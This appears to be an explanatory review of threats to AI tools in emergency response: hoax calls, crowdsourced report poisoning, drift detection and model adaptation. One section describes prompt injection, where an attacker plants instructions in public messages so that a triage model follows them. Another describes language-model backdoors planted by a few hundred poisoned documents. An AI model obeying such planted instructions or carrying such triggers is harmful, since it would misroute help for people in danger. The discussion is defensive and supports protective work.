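Such errors can spread when software turns posts into situation reports. *LLM-based uncertainty assessment of social media situational signals for crisis reporting* (2026) criticises many such systems for treating every post as equally plausible once a classifier has categorised it. It argues that a report should state how confident readers can be in each claim.

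### The January 2025 exercise

On 30 January 2025, the Center for AI Policy, a Washington research and advocacy organisation, and Fairfax County, Virginia, held a tabletop exercise, in which people talk through invented emergencies. According to the Center's *CAIP Convenes Tabletop Exercise on AI Threats to Emergency Response* (2025), the participants came from public safety agencies, federal agencies, national public safety associations and the private sector. They watched presentations on where AI was heading, then discussed scenarios based on existing tools and on threats that AI safety experts expected within 6 to 12 months. The possible consequences ranged from delayed responses to long shutdowns.

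Reddish (2025), in *Building Resilience to AI’s Disruptions to Emergency Response*, describes the main concerns as cyberattacks on 911 centres, misinformation that undermines trust in responders, and AI-generated calls that operators cannot tell from real ones. Reddish worked for the Center and is also a certified firefighter. He recommends that fire departments do five things:

- call back to verify unusual orders
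- write procedures for suspected AI-generated false alarms
- set up information channels that their staff trust
- train with antidote kits for nerve agents
- keep up with what AI can do

The call-back advice addresses the danger that someone could clone a station officer's voice and tell a crew to take its engine across town for training, leaving the area uncovered when a fire starts.

Before the exercise, 87% of emergency responders surveyed were slightly or not at all concerned about AI disrupting their work. Reddish reports that by the end, the overwhelming majority of participants were significantly more concerned and believed that such disruption could happen within six months. The survey recorded what participants expected, not how often such disruption happens, and their opinions changed after presentations chosen by an organisation that campaigns for AI regulation. All the dated AI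 cases above happened after those six months had passed, and they were hoaxes about a school, a bridge or a family, not the vast numbers of false calls Reddish warns about. Calling back to check an unusual order is still sensible even if cloned voices turn out to be rare, because it takes little effort.

### Combining reports from a crowd

Some emergency maps use reports that people submit through an app. In *Characterizing Improper Input Validation Vulnerabilities of Mobile Crowdsourcing Services*, Khan, Woszczyk and You (2021) tested ten services that collect such reports, for emergencies and other purposes. Eight had serious flaws in how they checked incoming data. The services accepted 7,400 faked requests, including posts about robberies and gunshots that never happened and fitness records with impossible speeds. The companies may have fixed the flaws since then. Khan and colleagues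 recommend checks that are easy to add, but a check for impossible values would not catch a false report of an ordinary robbery.

An agency can also limit how much a false report affects its estimate. Suppose 20 people report the depth of water in a street. Fourteen correctly say 0.3 metres, and six falsely say 3 metres. The mean is

(14 × 0.3 + 6 × 3) / 20 = 1.11 metres,

which nobody reported and which would keep most vehicles out. The median, the middle value when the reports are in order, is 0.3 metres. One person claiming 100 metres could raise the mean of 20 reports above 5 metres but would barely affect the median.

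The median fails once false reports are in the majority. If 11 of the 20 reports falsely say 3 metres, the median is 3 metres. An attacker who adds false reports to the 14 genuine ones, instead of replacing some of them, needs 15 for a majority. It is easier to create 15 fake accounts than to recruit 15 people, so the median works much better if each person can report only once.

The median can also hide the people in most danger. If the six reports of 3 metres came from an underpass at the end of the street, they would be true, and the median would still be 0.3 metres. Calculating a separate median for each small area would reveal the underpass, but in an area with only three reports, two false ones would be enough to make the median wrong.

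Source weighting gives more influence to people whose reports seem reliable. One simple version starts with the mean of all reports, then repeatedly recalculates it with each report weighted by 1/d², where d is the report's distance from the current estimate. With six false reports, the estimate moves from 1.11 metres to 0.50 and then 0.31. With 11, it starts at 1.79 and moves to 2.04, then 2.47, and on towards 3. The honest minority then get low weights, as if they were unreliable, and if the agency keeps those weights, they could also have less influence on later estimates.

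*RDPP-TD* (2025), which proposes a reputation-based weighting scheme, lists collusion among the threats to such systems. A contributor with a good record can also still send a false report. *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (2021) showed that malicious contributors could blend in with normal ones while distorting the estimates for particular items. The more basic problem in a disaster is that most people who report have never done so before, so the agency has no record to use in weighting their reports.

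### Checking callers without turning them away

The FBI lists signs of a swatting call, including an internet phone number, mispronounced place names, vague details, a calm voice and no other callers. Each also occurs in some genuine calls. A tourist may mispronounce the street, a person in shock may sound calm, and a fire at an isolated farm may have only one witness. The FBI advises people to consider the signs together and in context. KBIA reports that synthetic voices can now hesitate and say "um", so signs based on the caller's manner are becoming less useful.

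Even an accurate detector would mostly flag genuine callers, because hoaxes are rare. Suppose a centre takes 100,000 calls a year, five of them hoaxes, and a detector flags four of the five hoaxes and 1% of the genuine calls. It would flag about 1,000 genuine callers to catch four hoaxers. If the centre sent help more slowly to everyone flagged, it would mainly delay help to people who needed it. Callers with unfamiliar accents or internet phones would be delayed more often if the detector relied on those features.

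Reddish asks whether a crew that has answered nine fake calls about burning buildings should respond to the tenth. If a missed emergency is 20 times as bad as a wasted trip, as assumed earlier, the crew should respond whenever the chance of a real fire exceeds 1/21. One in ten is well above that. The calculation changes if the trip would leave no crew for a confirmed fire. Dispatchers' associations told KBIA that centres will keep sending help to every report of a threat to life, even when there are signs of a hoax.

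Checking a report therefore does the least harm if it happens while help is on its way. According to the British government's account of the Lancaster case, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Railways* (2025), Network Rail treats an unconfirmed picture like a phone call from the public. It warns or stops trains and sends inspectors while comparing the report with drivers' accounts, cameras and sensors on the structure. Network Rail thereby limited the delays without assuming that the picture was fake.

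Calling back is most useful when the dispatcher uses a number she already has. Ringing the number the call came from may only reach the hoaxer again, whereas staff at a school's front desk can say whether anyone has heard shots. The Public Safety Threat Alliance recommends arranging such contacts with schools and companies in advance. An unanswered call doesn't prove a hoax, though, because a person hiding from an intruder may not be able to answer, or a storm may have cut the line.

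Detailed questions and identity checks can also lead an agency to reject genuine reports. According to KBIA, APCO, a dispatchers' association, is developing questions about details that an AI could not find online or guess, but a child or a visitor might not know the answers either. Requiring a registered account would make it harder to send thousands of false reports, but it would also exclude people who have borrowed a phone or are afraid of the authorities. An agency could accept reports with or without registration and use registration only to decide which to check further.

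New Orleans filters some 911 calls automatically but leaves most doubtful cases to people. When all operators are busy and a call comes from within 200 metres of a known incident, an automated voice asks whether the caller is reporting that incident. Any answer except "yes", including a confused or unexpected one, returns the caller to the queue for a human operator, according to The Blaze's *New Orleans 911 shoots down report that it is replacing humans* (2026). The filter is meant for many genuine calls about one crash, and a hoaxer can get past it by saying "no".

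### Instructions hidden in messages

An LLM that sorts emergency messages receives both its operator's instructions and the public's messages as text. An attacker can therefore put an instruction in a message, hoping the model will follow it instead of treating it as part of the report. This is called prompt injection. Like input tampering, it leaves the model unchanged, but the attacker needs no access beyond the ability to send a message.

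The damage a hidden instruction can do depends on what the software lets the model do. If the model can only sort one message into one of ten categories, the worst result is that this message gets the wrong category. If it summarises hundreds of posts, one hostile post could affect how the summary describes all the others. The risk is greater still if the model can close calls or move ambulances. Telling the model to ignore instructions inside messages may help, but it may still follow them. Limits enforced by ordinary software are more dependable, such as requiring an operator's approval before any call is closed.

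### How corrupted examples change a model

Training, as described at the start, searches for the function f with the lowest average loss on past cases. Suppose an attacker adds m corrupted examples to n genuine ones. Writing x′ and y′ for the corrupted inputs and answers, training now minimises

(1/(n + m)) · [L(f(x₁), y₁) + … + L(f(xₙ), yₙ) + L(f(x′₁), y′₁) + … + L(f(x′ₘ), y′ₘ)].

A corrupted training example counts as much as a genuine one. In label flipping, the attacker changes the label but not the input, for instance by marking requests for help as chatter. In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters the input while the label still looks right. The attacker may want to make the model worse in general or to cause one particular mistake.

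The harm a false label does depends on how many similar genuine examples are in the training data. When a classifier cannot tell a group of inputs apart, its best prediction under the usual loss is the share of each label in that group. If 300 images of collapsed roofs are labeled "damaged" and an attacker adds 30 similar images labeled "intact", the predicted chance of damage falls only from 100% to 91%.

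The harm from poisoned data also depends on the type of model. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) flipped labels in a standard collection of handwritten digits. With 20% of the data poisoned, logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, lost about 7 percentage points of accuracy. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, lost less than one. Large neural networks may be more vulnerable. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) cites research in which deep networks fitted completely random labels perfectly and then failed on new data.

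Targeted label flips can do far more damage. *Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security* (2025) studied a network whose members train a model together. Flipping every label held by the 70 members whose data mattered most cut average accuracy to 53%, which the paper describes as basically random guessing. The paper acknowledges that a real attacker might not know which members to target. Neither experiment used data from an emergency service.

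### A few hundred documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker must control a fixed share of a model's training data to poison it. If so, large models would be hard to poison, because they train on so much text. The team included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The documents taught the models a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. In this case, the models produced gibberish whenever they met a particular phrase.

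The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when the researchers fine-tuned an already trained model to obey harmful requests after a trigger. This may be partly because genuine text almost never contains the trigger, so there are almost no clean examples to outweigh the poisoned ones. In the example of the collapsed roofs, by contrast, 300 correct labels outweighed the 30 false ones.

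The result is strong evidence against relying on the quantity of training data for protection. It does not show that anyone has poisoned an emergency system, or that 250 documents could make a model ignore requests for rescue. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour and easy to notice. An attacker would also have to get the documents past any filtering and the trigger into a real message. Further training on clean text gradually weakened a related backdoor that made the model switch languages, though the researchers did not know what determines how long such behaviour lasts.

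Ordinary tests offer little protection against backdoors, because a model with a backdoor behaves normally without the trigger. An agency could test every update on past emergencies with trusted labels and still miss the backdoor. This test would be more likely to catch poisoning that makes the model worse overall.

### False reports as training data

Models that learn during use are more exposed to poisoning because an attacker does not need access to the original data. Twenty false labels are 0.02% of an archive of 100,000, but 20% of 100 labels made on the day of a disaster. A damage mapper is fairly safe from outsiders if an agency's own analysts train it, but not if it takes labels from the public. *Online AutoML* (2026) reports that few studies have examined the security of automated systems that keep learning from live data.

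Hoax calls can poison a model even if nobody intends it. The Public Safety Threat Alliance found that agencies often log swatting under broad headings such as "false alarm" or "misuse of emergency lines". If a centre trains a model to prioritise calls using those records, a hoax about a school shooting and an accidental alarm may carry the same label. The model could then learn that calls describing a school shooting are often false alarms and give low priority to a real one. A separate code for confirmed hoaxes would let engineers exclude them from the training data, provided that someone enters the code after the response ends.

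## Detecting that the data have changed

A model given unfamiliar data usually keeps producing answers that look normal, as the weather networks trained without strong cyclones did for Hurricane Lee. Engineers can add monitoring software, but they have to decide what it should flag: a single input unlike the training data, a change in the whole stream of inputs, or a fall in accuracy.

Any of these can happen without the others. A damage mapper trained on summer images may still label a snow-covered house correctly. A hospital's patients can change as a group without any one of them being unusual, for example if the share over age 80 rises from 20% to 40%. And a new definition of sepsis can make an alert less accurate without changing any patient's chart.

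### Scoring a single input

Out-of-distribution detection flags single inputs that are unlike the training data. Most methods use numbers that a classifier already calculates. The classifier gives each class k a raw score zₖ and turns the K raw scores into probabilities,

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / [exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)].

The confidence score is the largest of these probabilities, and a low score suggests an unfamiliar input. But an unfamiliar input can also get a high confidence score, partly because the probabilities depend only on the differences between raw scores. For example, raw scores of 10 and 2 give the same confidence, 99.97%, as raw scores of 2 and −6.

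The energy score also reflects how high the raw scores are:

E = −log[exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)].

An input's energy is about −10 when the model's raw scores are 10 and 2, and about −2 when they are 2 and −6. Familiar inputs tend to produce higher raw scores, so the input with an energy of −2 is more suspicious.

Feature-distance scores use an earlier stage of the network, the list of numbers h from which it calculates the raw scores. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far h is from the nearest class average μₖ in the training data,

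d = min over k of √[(h − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μₖ)],

where Σ describes how much the features normally vary. A difference of 3 units counts for a lot in a feature that hardly varies among training images, and for little in one that often varies by 10.

### Results on satellite and aerial images

Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, trained a classifier on one public collection of aerial scenes, then tested whether such scores could identify images that came from another collection but showed the same kinds of scene. The scenes were ordinary, though the researchers had in mind drones for disaster response and search and rescue.

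In *Distribution Shifts at Scale*, Ekim, Tadesse and colleagues (2024) ran seven tests of covariate shift. In six, a network trained on xBD disaster images from one event was tested on images from another event, or from before the same event. The seventh covered land use in western and eastern Europe. They also proposed a method, TARDIS, which groups training images and new images by their features. It labels new images as unfamiliar if their group contains few training images, then trains a simple classifier to recognise others like them.

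In the table, AUROC measures how well a score ranks unfamiliar images above familiar ones. "False alarms" is the share of familiar images flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

| Score | AUROC, Almansour and Tonguz | False alarms | AUROC, Ekim and colleagues | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.72 | 83% | 0.92 | 25% |
| Energy | – | – | 0.91 | 22% |
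| Feature distance | 0.77 | 85% | 0.88 | 22% |
| ReAct (limits extreme feature values) | 0.73 | 84% | 0.94 | 15% |
| TARDIS | – | – | 0.98 | 11% |

TARDIS may not be better than the other methods. Ekim and colleagues also list its results for each test, which average 0.95 with 20% false alarms. TARDIS needs a batch of images from the new place before it can score any of them.

The gap between the two studies probably arises because Almansour and Tonguz used only scene types found in both collections, while two disasters can differ in landscape, building style and hazard. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *RS-OOD* that existing methods are poorly suited to satellite and aerial images, partly because data are scarce and scenes contain structures at many scales.

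Even a detector that perfectly separated new data from familiar data would be a poor guide to a classifier's errors. Almansour and Tonguz's classifier was right on 98.2% of images from the familiar collection and 84.4% of those from the new one. A detector that flagged every image from the new collection and no others would flag more than five correctly classified images for each misclassified one.

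### When every disaster is unusual

TARDIS distinguished images of a flood in Nepal from images of one in the American Midwest with an AUROC of 1.00, and images of two Californian wildfires from each other with an AUROC of 0.93. This detection is impressive, but responders, who already know that they are dealing with a new disaster, need to know whether the model will work on it.

Suppose a damage mapper fails on 40% of new disasters. A detector raises an alarm on all of those, and on 95% of the disasters where the mapper works. After an alarm, the chance that the mapper will fail is

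0.40 / (0.40 + 0.60 × 0.95) = 41%.

The alarm has raised the estimate by one percentage point. If it sounded for every disaster, it would not change the estimate at all.

An image may also look unusual because it shows damage, so software that discards unusual images could discard images of the worst-hit streets. TARDIS distinguished images taken after a Portuguese wildfire from images taken before it with an AUROC of 0.95, though a change of season or light may have helped. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* questions whether damaged buildings count as anomalies, because a disaster changes how buildings look across the whole area.

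A more useful comparison is with other images from the same response. A tile that differs from other tiles of the same town may be hazy or misaligned, and an analyst can check it. Engineers could also hold out each past disaster in turn, record how unusual it looked and how well the model performed on it, and raise an alarm only when a new disaster looks more unusual than every past disaster on which the model performed well. But xBD has only 19 disasters, too few to set the alarm threshold precisely.

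### Testing a stream through the model's outputs

A two-sample test compares a batch of new cases with a batch of reference cases. It calculates how likely a difference at least this large would be if both batches came from the same distribution. Comparing images value by value works badly because each has so many values, so Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, tried several ways of compressing them first. The most successful overall was to use the outputs of the classifier that engineers wanted to monitor:

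1. Run reference images that were not used in training through the classifier, and record the probability it gives each class.
2. Do the same with the new images.
3. For each class, calculate the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, D = max over t of |F_ref(t) − F_new(t)|, where F(t) is the share of images whose probability is at most t.
4. Raise an alarm if any class has a p-value below 5% divided by the number of classes. The division, called the Bonferroni correction, keeps the overall rate of false alarms at or below 5%.

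*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) explains why outputs can reveal label shift. Take the detector from the start, which flags 85% of damaged buildings and clears 85% of intact ones. If a share π of buildings is damaged, it flags

0.85π + 0.15(1 − π) = 0.15 + 0.70π

of all buildings. When damage falls from 35% to 5%, the flagged share falls from 39.5% to 18.5%, which a test can pick up without any labels. A detector that guessed at random would flag half the buildings in both towns and reveal nothing.

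Rabanser and colleagues altered sets of handwritten digits and small photographs, for example by adding noise, rotating the images or removing part of a class. The table shows how often their best method detected the change.

| Size of shift | 100 new images | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 14% | 40% | 54% |
| Medium | 38% | 66% | 76% |
| Large | 82% | 96% | 100% |

Removing some or all images of one class was among the hardest changes to detect, with a detection rate of 7% for 100 new images. This is label shift, but the digits and photographs had ten classes, so removing one changed the mix of classes less than a mild storm could change the mix of damage levels on a map.

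### How many cases a test needs

With n reference cases and m new ones, a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test at the 5% level raises an alarm when

D > 1.36 · √[(n + m)/(nm)].

With 10,000 reference cases, detecting a change requires a gap between the two cumulative distributions of about 0.137 if 100 new cases have arrived, 0.045 if 1,000 have, and 0.019 if 10,000 have. With only 100 new cases, adding reference cases hardly helps, because even an unlimited number would lower the required gap only to 0.136.

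A gap of 0.137 means that the share of cases below some cut-off has changed by 13.7 percentage points. The fall in damage from 35% to 5% changes the flagged share by 21 points, so the test would nearly always detect it from the first 100 buildings. A fall from 35% to 20% changes the flagged share by only 10.5 points, and the test would usually miss it with 100 buildings. Testing ten outputs with the Bonferroni correction raises the required gap for 100 cases to 0.174.

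Early detection therefore catches only large shifts, and it can still take days. The emergency department in Perth saw about 208 patients a day, so it would need about five days to collect data on 1,000. After Hurricane Debby, the drone model assessed only 222 buildings in total, so the gap required for detection would still have been about 0.09 at the end.

Small batches are enough to detect a large shift. In Almansour and Tonguz's tests, one of eight tools needed only 16 images to consistently detect that the image collection had changed, although others needed more. Their detection rate counts only batches that had changed, so a tool that always raised an alarm would score 100%.

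Large batches have the opposite problem, because a test on 10,000 new cases can raise an alarm over a change of two percentage points. Engineers can require a minimum size of change as well as statistical significance. *Harbormaster* (2026), which describes a system for spotting unusual behaviour by ships, does this with the population stability index. It divides the cases into bins and adds up

(q_new − q_ref) · ln(q_new / q_ref)

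over all bins, where q is the share of cases in a bin. The system reports drift if the index is at least 0.25, or if it is at least 0.1 and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is also significant. The fall in damage from 35% to 5% gives an index of 0.22, even though it ruins the detector's precision. An agency that used only the 0.25 cut-off would miss it. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) calls such cut-offs ad hoc and proposes thresholds with a known rate of false alarms.

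Repeating a test also produces false alarms. If an agency runs an independent test at the 5% level every day for 30 days, the chance of at least one false alarm is 79% even if nothing changes. *What Changed?* (2026) raises this objection to monitors that apply an ordinary test to every new block of data.

### ADWIN and windows of varying length

A fixed batch size forces a choice between speed and sensitivity. ADWIN (adaptive windowing) avoids making that choice in advance by using a window that grows while the data are stable and shrinks after a change. As *An Empirical Study of Uncertainty Estimation Techniques for Detecting Drift* (2023) describes it, the method adds each new value to the window, then looks for a point that splits the window into an older and a newer part with clearly different averages. If it finds one, it reports drift and discards the older part.

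For values between 0 and 1, the basic version requires the two averages to differ by more than

√[(1/2m) · ln(4n/δ)], with 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁,

where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of older and newer values, n is their total, and δ limits the rate of false alarms. Suppose that ADWIN tracks a model's error rate with δ = 0.05. After 1,000 cases under the old conditions and 100 under the new, the error rate must have changed by 25 percentage points. After 1,000 new cases, 11 points are enough. These thresholds are higher than those for a single Kolmogorov-Smirnov test because ADWIN checks many possible splits after every case.

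Tracking the error rate requires correct answers, which may arrive late or never. ADWIN can also track a number that doesn't depend on them, such as the model's confidence. But ADWIN compares only averages, so it would miss a change in which half the patients became sicker and half became healthier by the same amount.

Some of the early work on drift in disaster data used social media. Suprem, Musaev and Pu (2019), in *Concept Drift Adaptive Physical Event Detection for Social Media Streams*, built a landslide detector with classifiers trained in 2014. The version that adapted to drift reached an accuracy of 0.988, compared with 0.762 for one that never changed. This comparison does not isolate the value of detecting drift, because regular retraining without checking for drift might have worked as well.

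### Chest X-rays during Covid-19

The pandemic was a real test of drift detection in hospitals. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada. They repeatedly compared 500 recent images with 500 older ones, using both a compressed version of each image and a classifier's outputs for 14 findings.

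The test detected the arrival of Covid-19 and the end of the first wave, each after a delay. The classifier's average AUROC barely changed, so a hospital that tracked only AUROC would not have noticed the new disease in its data. The stable AUROC is only limited evidence that the classifier was still safe to use, because Covid-19 was not one of the 14 findings and the labels used to score the classifier came from software that read the radiologists' reports. Kore and colleagues warn that drift can make such automatic labels unreliable.

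They also altered the mix of patients to see how many images the test needed. With 500 images, it never detected an increase in the share of men, even when extra men made up half of the new batch. With 4,000 images, it detected the change once extra men made up 40%. The test could detect Covid-19 with 500 images, presumably because the disease changed the X-rays much more.

Sensitivity also varied between groups. With 4,000 images, the test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but detected an increase in patients over 65 only when it reached 30%. Kore and colleagues could not explain the difference. The lower sensitivity for older patients would be a serious weakness in an emergency that mainly affected them.

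Fewer patients came for X-rays at the start of the pandemic, so Kore and colleagues had to extend the time window until it contained 500 images. An emergency can thus slow detection by reducing the number of ordinary cases.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

A drift alarm does not reveal how much accuracy has changed. Importance weighting estimates the new accuracy from labelled reference cases, giving more weight to the kinds of case that have become more common. Each reference case x gets the weight

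w(x) = p_new(x) / p_ref(x),

and the estimated error is the weighted average of the model's errors on those cases.

In the hazy coast example described at the start, 5% of the reference images are hazy, compared with 60% of the new ones. Each hazy reference image therefore gets a weight of 0.60/0.05 = 12, and each clear one gets a weight of 0.40/0.95 = 0.42. With these weights, the estimated error is 26%, which matches the model's true error on that coast.

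This estimate may be based on very few cases. If only 50 of 1,000 labelled reference images are hazy, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points. If none are hazy, weighting cannot make up for the missing information. Engineers also have to estimate the weights, which is much harder for whole images than for a single property like haze.

The method also assumes that p(y | x) stays the same, as *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out. The paper adds that researchers have mostly studied such estimates under strong assumptions about the source of the change, although a change in population and a fault in the data can occur together. The Florida drone flights had both problems, with different storms and misaligned maps.

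Other methods use the model's confidence. If a model is well calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, and its average confidence equals its accuracy. But a shift can also spoil the calibration, as the fall in damage from 35% to 5% does.

Labelled cases from past disasters may be a poor basis for any of these estimates. *Advancing All-Weather Building Damage Mapping to the Instance Level* reports that in the international damage-mapping contest of 2026, the team that ranked first on familiar disasters scored 0.513 on them and 0.069 on two unseen ones. The teams' rankings on familiar and unseen disasters had a correlation of only 0.35, so the familiar scores were also a poor guide to which model to choose. The second-placed team had a better warning than most because it also tested its model on a disaster held out of training, and its score fell from 0.267 to 0.148.

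### Alarms about harmless changes

Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of objects seen from one side and tested it on photographs from the other side. Their shift detector correctly reported a shift, but the classifier was just as accurate as before. The detector even reported a shift between the official training and test images of a standard digit collection, apparently because the sixes in one set leaned slightly to the right.

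An experiment by Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, shows why this can happen. The final layer of their chest X-ray classifiers turns 1,024 features h into raw scores z = Wh + b. If a change δ satisfies Wδ = 0, then

W(h + δ) + b = Wh + b,

and every output stays the same. The classifiers have far fewer outputs than features, so nearly all directions in which the features can move have no effect on the answers. Badea and colleagues made six changes of this kind. A monitor that tracked the features raised an alarm for all six, and a monitor that tracked the outputs raised none.

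They then altered the images themselves in 30 ways, including blur, rotation and changes in brightness, and tested two classifiers on each. The feature monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. With unaltered images, both monitors raised false alarms in 3% to 7% of tests. Some of the detected changes were not harmful by every measure. For example, the classifiers' calibration improved in 22 of the 60 cases.

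Badea and colleagues also tested which signals could predict the harm. The change in average predicted probability was the best predictor of how much the Brier score worsened, with a typical error less than half that of assuming average harm. For the loss in AUROC, however, its error was 63% larger than that of the same assumption. A hospital therefore has to decide which kind of harm matters before it chooses a monitor.

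The changes to the images were artificial, and both classifiers fell short of the quality standard the researchers had set in advance. Two better classifiers gave the same result for changes that do not affect the outputs, so that finding is fairly secure. The signal that best predicts harm could easily be different for damage maps or emergency calls.

### Harm that leaves the inputs unchanged

Concept shift can reduce accuracy without changing the inputs. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) gives a simple theoretical case in which the inputs keep the same distribution but some of the correct answers flip at random.

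Suppose a damage mapper is right about 90% of buildings. An agency then changes its definition of "damaged", which reverses the correct answer for 20% of buildings, regardless of whether the mapper was right about them. Its accuracy falls to

0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 74%.

The images are the same as before, so the model's features, outputs and confidence are the same too. A two-sample test would raise an alarm no more often than its false-alarm rate. Importance weighting would give every reference case a weight of 1, so the mapper's estimated accuracy would still be 90%.

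Real concept shift often comes with some change in the inputs. Covid-19, for example, altered both the mix of patients and what a fever indicated. An alarm based on the inputs may then go off at the right hospital and the right time, but it cannot show that the relation between fever and sepsis has changed. Deliberate tampering can also go undetected, as it did with the altered weather data, and Rabanser and colleagues do not present their tests as a defence against a determined attacker.

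Detecting concept shift therefore requires some correct answers from the new conditions, though not necessarily many. If the agency checked 100 randomly chosen buildings under its new definition, it would expect the mapper to be right on about 74 of them, with a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, which is enough to show that the old figure of 90% no longer holds.

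## Training and adapting models for new events

An agency that detects a change in its data still has the same model. Engineers can prepare a model before a disaster, using only data from past events, or adjust it afterwards with data from the new event. Adjusting it takes time, and takes longer if people have to label buildings.

### Training for the worst past event

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all past cases, so disasters that supplied most of the images dominate the result. Worst-group training sorts the cases into groups, such as one per disaster, and minimises the loss on whichever group the model handles worst:

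min over θ of [ max over g of (1/n_g) · Σ L(f(x; θ), y) ],

where θ stands for the numbers that training adjusts and the sum runs over the n_g cases in group g. Suppose 80% of the images show wildfires and 20% show earthquakes. Model A errs on 5% of the wildfire images and 30% of the earthquake images, while model B errs on 12% of both. Ordinary training prefers A, whose average error is 10%. Worst-group training prefers B, and so would an agency in an earthquake zone.

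If a new disaster is a mixture of the old groups, the model's error on it cannot exceed its error on the worst group. This guarantee does not cover new kinds of damage, which are not mixtures of old kinds. A single group that the model cannot learn can also dominate training. In the tests with coarse Sentinel images, even people could not see the damage from the Mexico earthquake, and worst-group training would keep prioritising that disaster at the expense of the others. *ODP-Bench* (2025) makes a related criticism, calling distributionally robust optimisation over-pessimistic. This method prepares a model for the worst distribution within a set distance of the training data.

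*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) groups methods meant to improve on ordinary training into four families. They make the features of different past events similar, simulate new events by holding out part of the past ones during training, alter the training images to imitate future changes, or add constraints to the training objective, as worst-group training does. The paper cites an earlier comparison in which carefully tuned ordinary training matched or beat prominent methods of this kind on several benchmarks. *ODP-Bench* also concludes that no current algorithm has shown a significant improvement over ordinary training. A thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), reaches the same conclusion for ordinary training that uses a modern network and altered copies of the training images.

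All three repeat earlier results from general benchmarks, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three separate tests on disasters would be. The disaster evidence supports the same conclusion, however. In the KTH study, giving equal weight to each combination of disaster and damage label barely helped, and the best change to the features recovered only 15% of the performance lost on new events.

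An alternative is to add data from more past disasters to the training set, but labelling it takes a lot of work. For the drone model later used in Florida, 130 people labelled 21,716 buildings from ten disasters, according to *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response*. Variation in image resolution still reduced the model's performance.

### Broad pretraining

Pretraining gives a network general features from a very large image collection before it learns from any damage labels. *Smart Transfer* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2026) starts from a version of DINOv3 pretrained on satellite images. In this pretraining, which needs no labels, one copy of the network learns to match another copy's description of the same picture after changes in cropping and colour. It also learns to fill in the description of hidden patches. A network whose pretraining images include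 roofs from many countries may then need fewer examples of damaged roofs.

Li and colleagues report promising results from testing their method on nine urban areas hit by the 2023 earthquake in Turkey, holding out one area at a time. This is an easier test than holding out a whole disaster, because the earthquake and the satellites were the same in every area. Some areas also had few labels. Gaziantep had 45 labelled buildings out of nearly 174,000, so any percentage measured on them has a margin of error of up to 15 points.

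Tests on whole new events have been less encouraging. Geospatial foundation models did no better than other networks in the studies of shifted satellite data described earlier. In *Bridging Transferability and Discriminability via Positive-Unlabeled Domain Adaptation for Building Damage Mapping*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that one such model, RemoteCLIP, still needed adapting with data from the new event after they had fine-tuned it on past disasters. Pretraining therefore looks more useful as a starting point for adaptation than as a replacement for it.

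### Synthetic extremes

Weather networks trained without strong cyclones failed to forecast them, so engineers might try adding artificial ones to the training data. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) turn real hurricanes into worse ones. (A grey swan is a plausible extreme that has not happened yet.) They use NeuralGCM, a weather model that solves equations for the atmosphere and adds a learned correction. Because software can calculate how each number in its starting state affects the forecast, they can work backwards from the storm they want:

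1. Take the estimated state of the atmosphere two to four days before a chosen time.
2. Run the forecast and measure how far it is from a very deep storm near the place where Hurricane Sandy came ashore in 2012.
3. Change the starting state slightly in the direction that brings the forecast closer to that storm.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times.

The quantity they minimise is

J = (h − G)² + a·C + b·D.

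Here h is the forecast height of the 1,000 hPa pressure surface at the chosen place, which is lower in a deeper storm, and G is an extremely low target for h. C is the mean squared change to the starting temperatures, and D is the mean squared change in the forecast over its first hour. The terms in C and D keep the starting state realistic. An attacker who wanted to put a false storm into a forecast would run nearly the same search.

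Hurricane Fiona travelled north to Nova Scotia in 2022. In the altered forecast, it turned west towards the US coast and reached a central pressure of 919 hPa, compared with 940 hPa for Hurricane Sandy. Altered forecasts of four other hurricanes produced similar storms, at 922 to 936 hPa. For Fiona, most of the effect came from changes to the surrounding weather, especially a trough of low pressure that merged with the hurricane. None of 1,000 forecasts with random changes of similar size produced a storm close to the altered one.

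These storms may be of limited use as training data. NeuralGCM's grid cells were 2.8 degrees (about 300 km) wide, too coarse to represent a hurricane's core. For the unaltered Fiona, it forecast a central pressure of 976 to 990 hPa, while the real pressure stayed near 930 to 935 hPa. The method could supply unusual tracks and mergers, but probably not the intense cores missing from the training data in the cyclone experiment. Hakim and Agrawal also caution that they cannot say how likely such storms are, and they leave training on them to future work.

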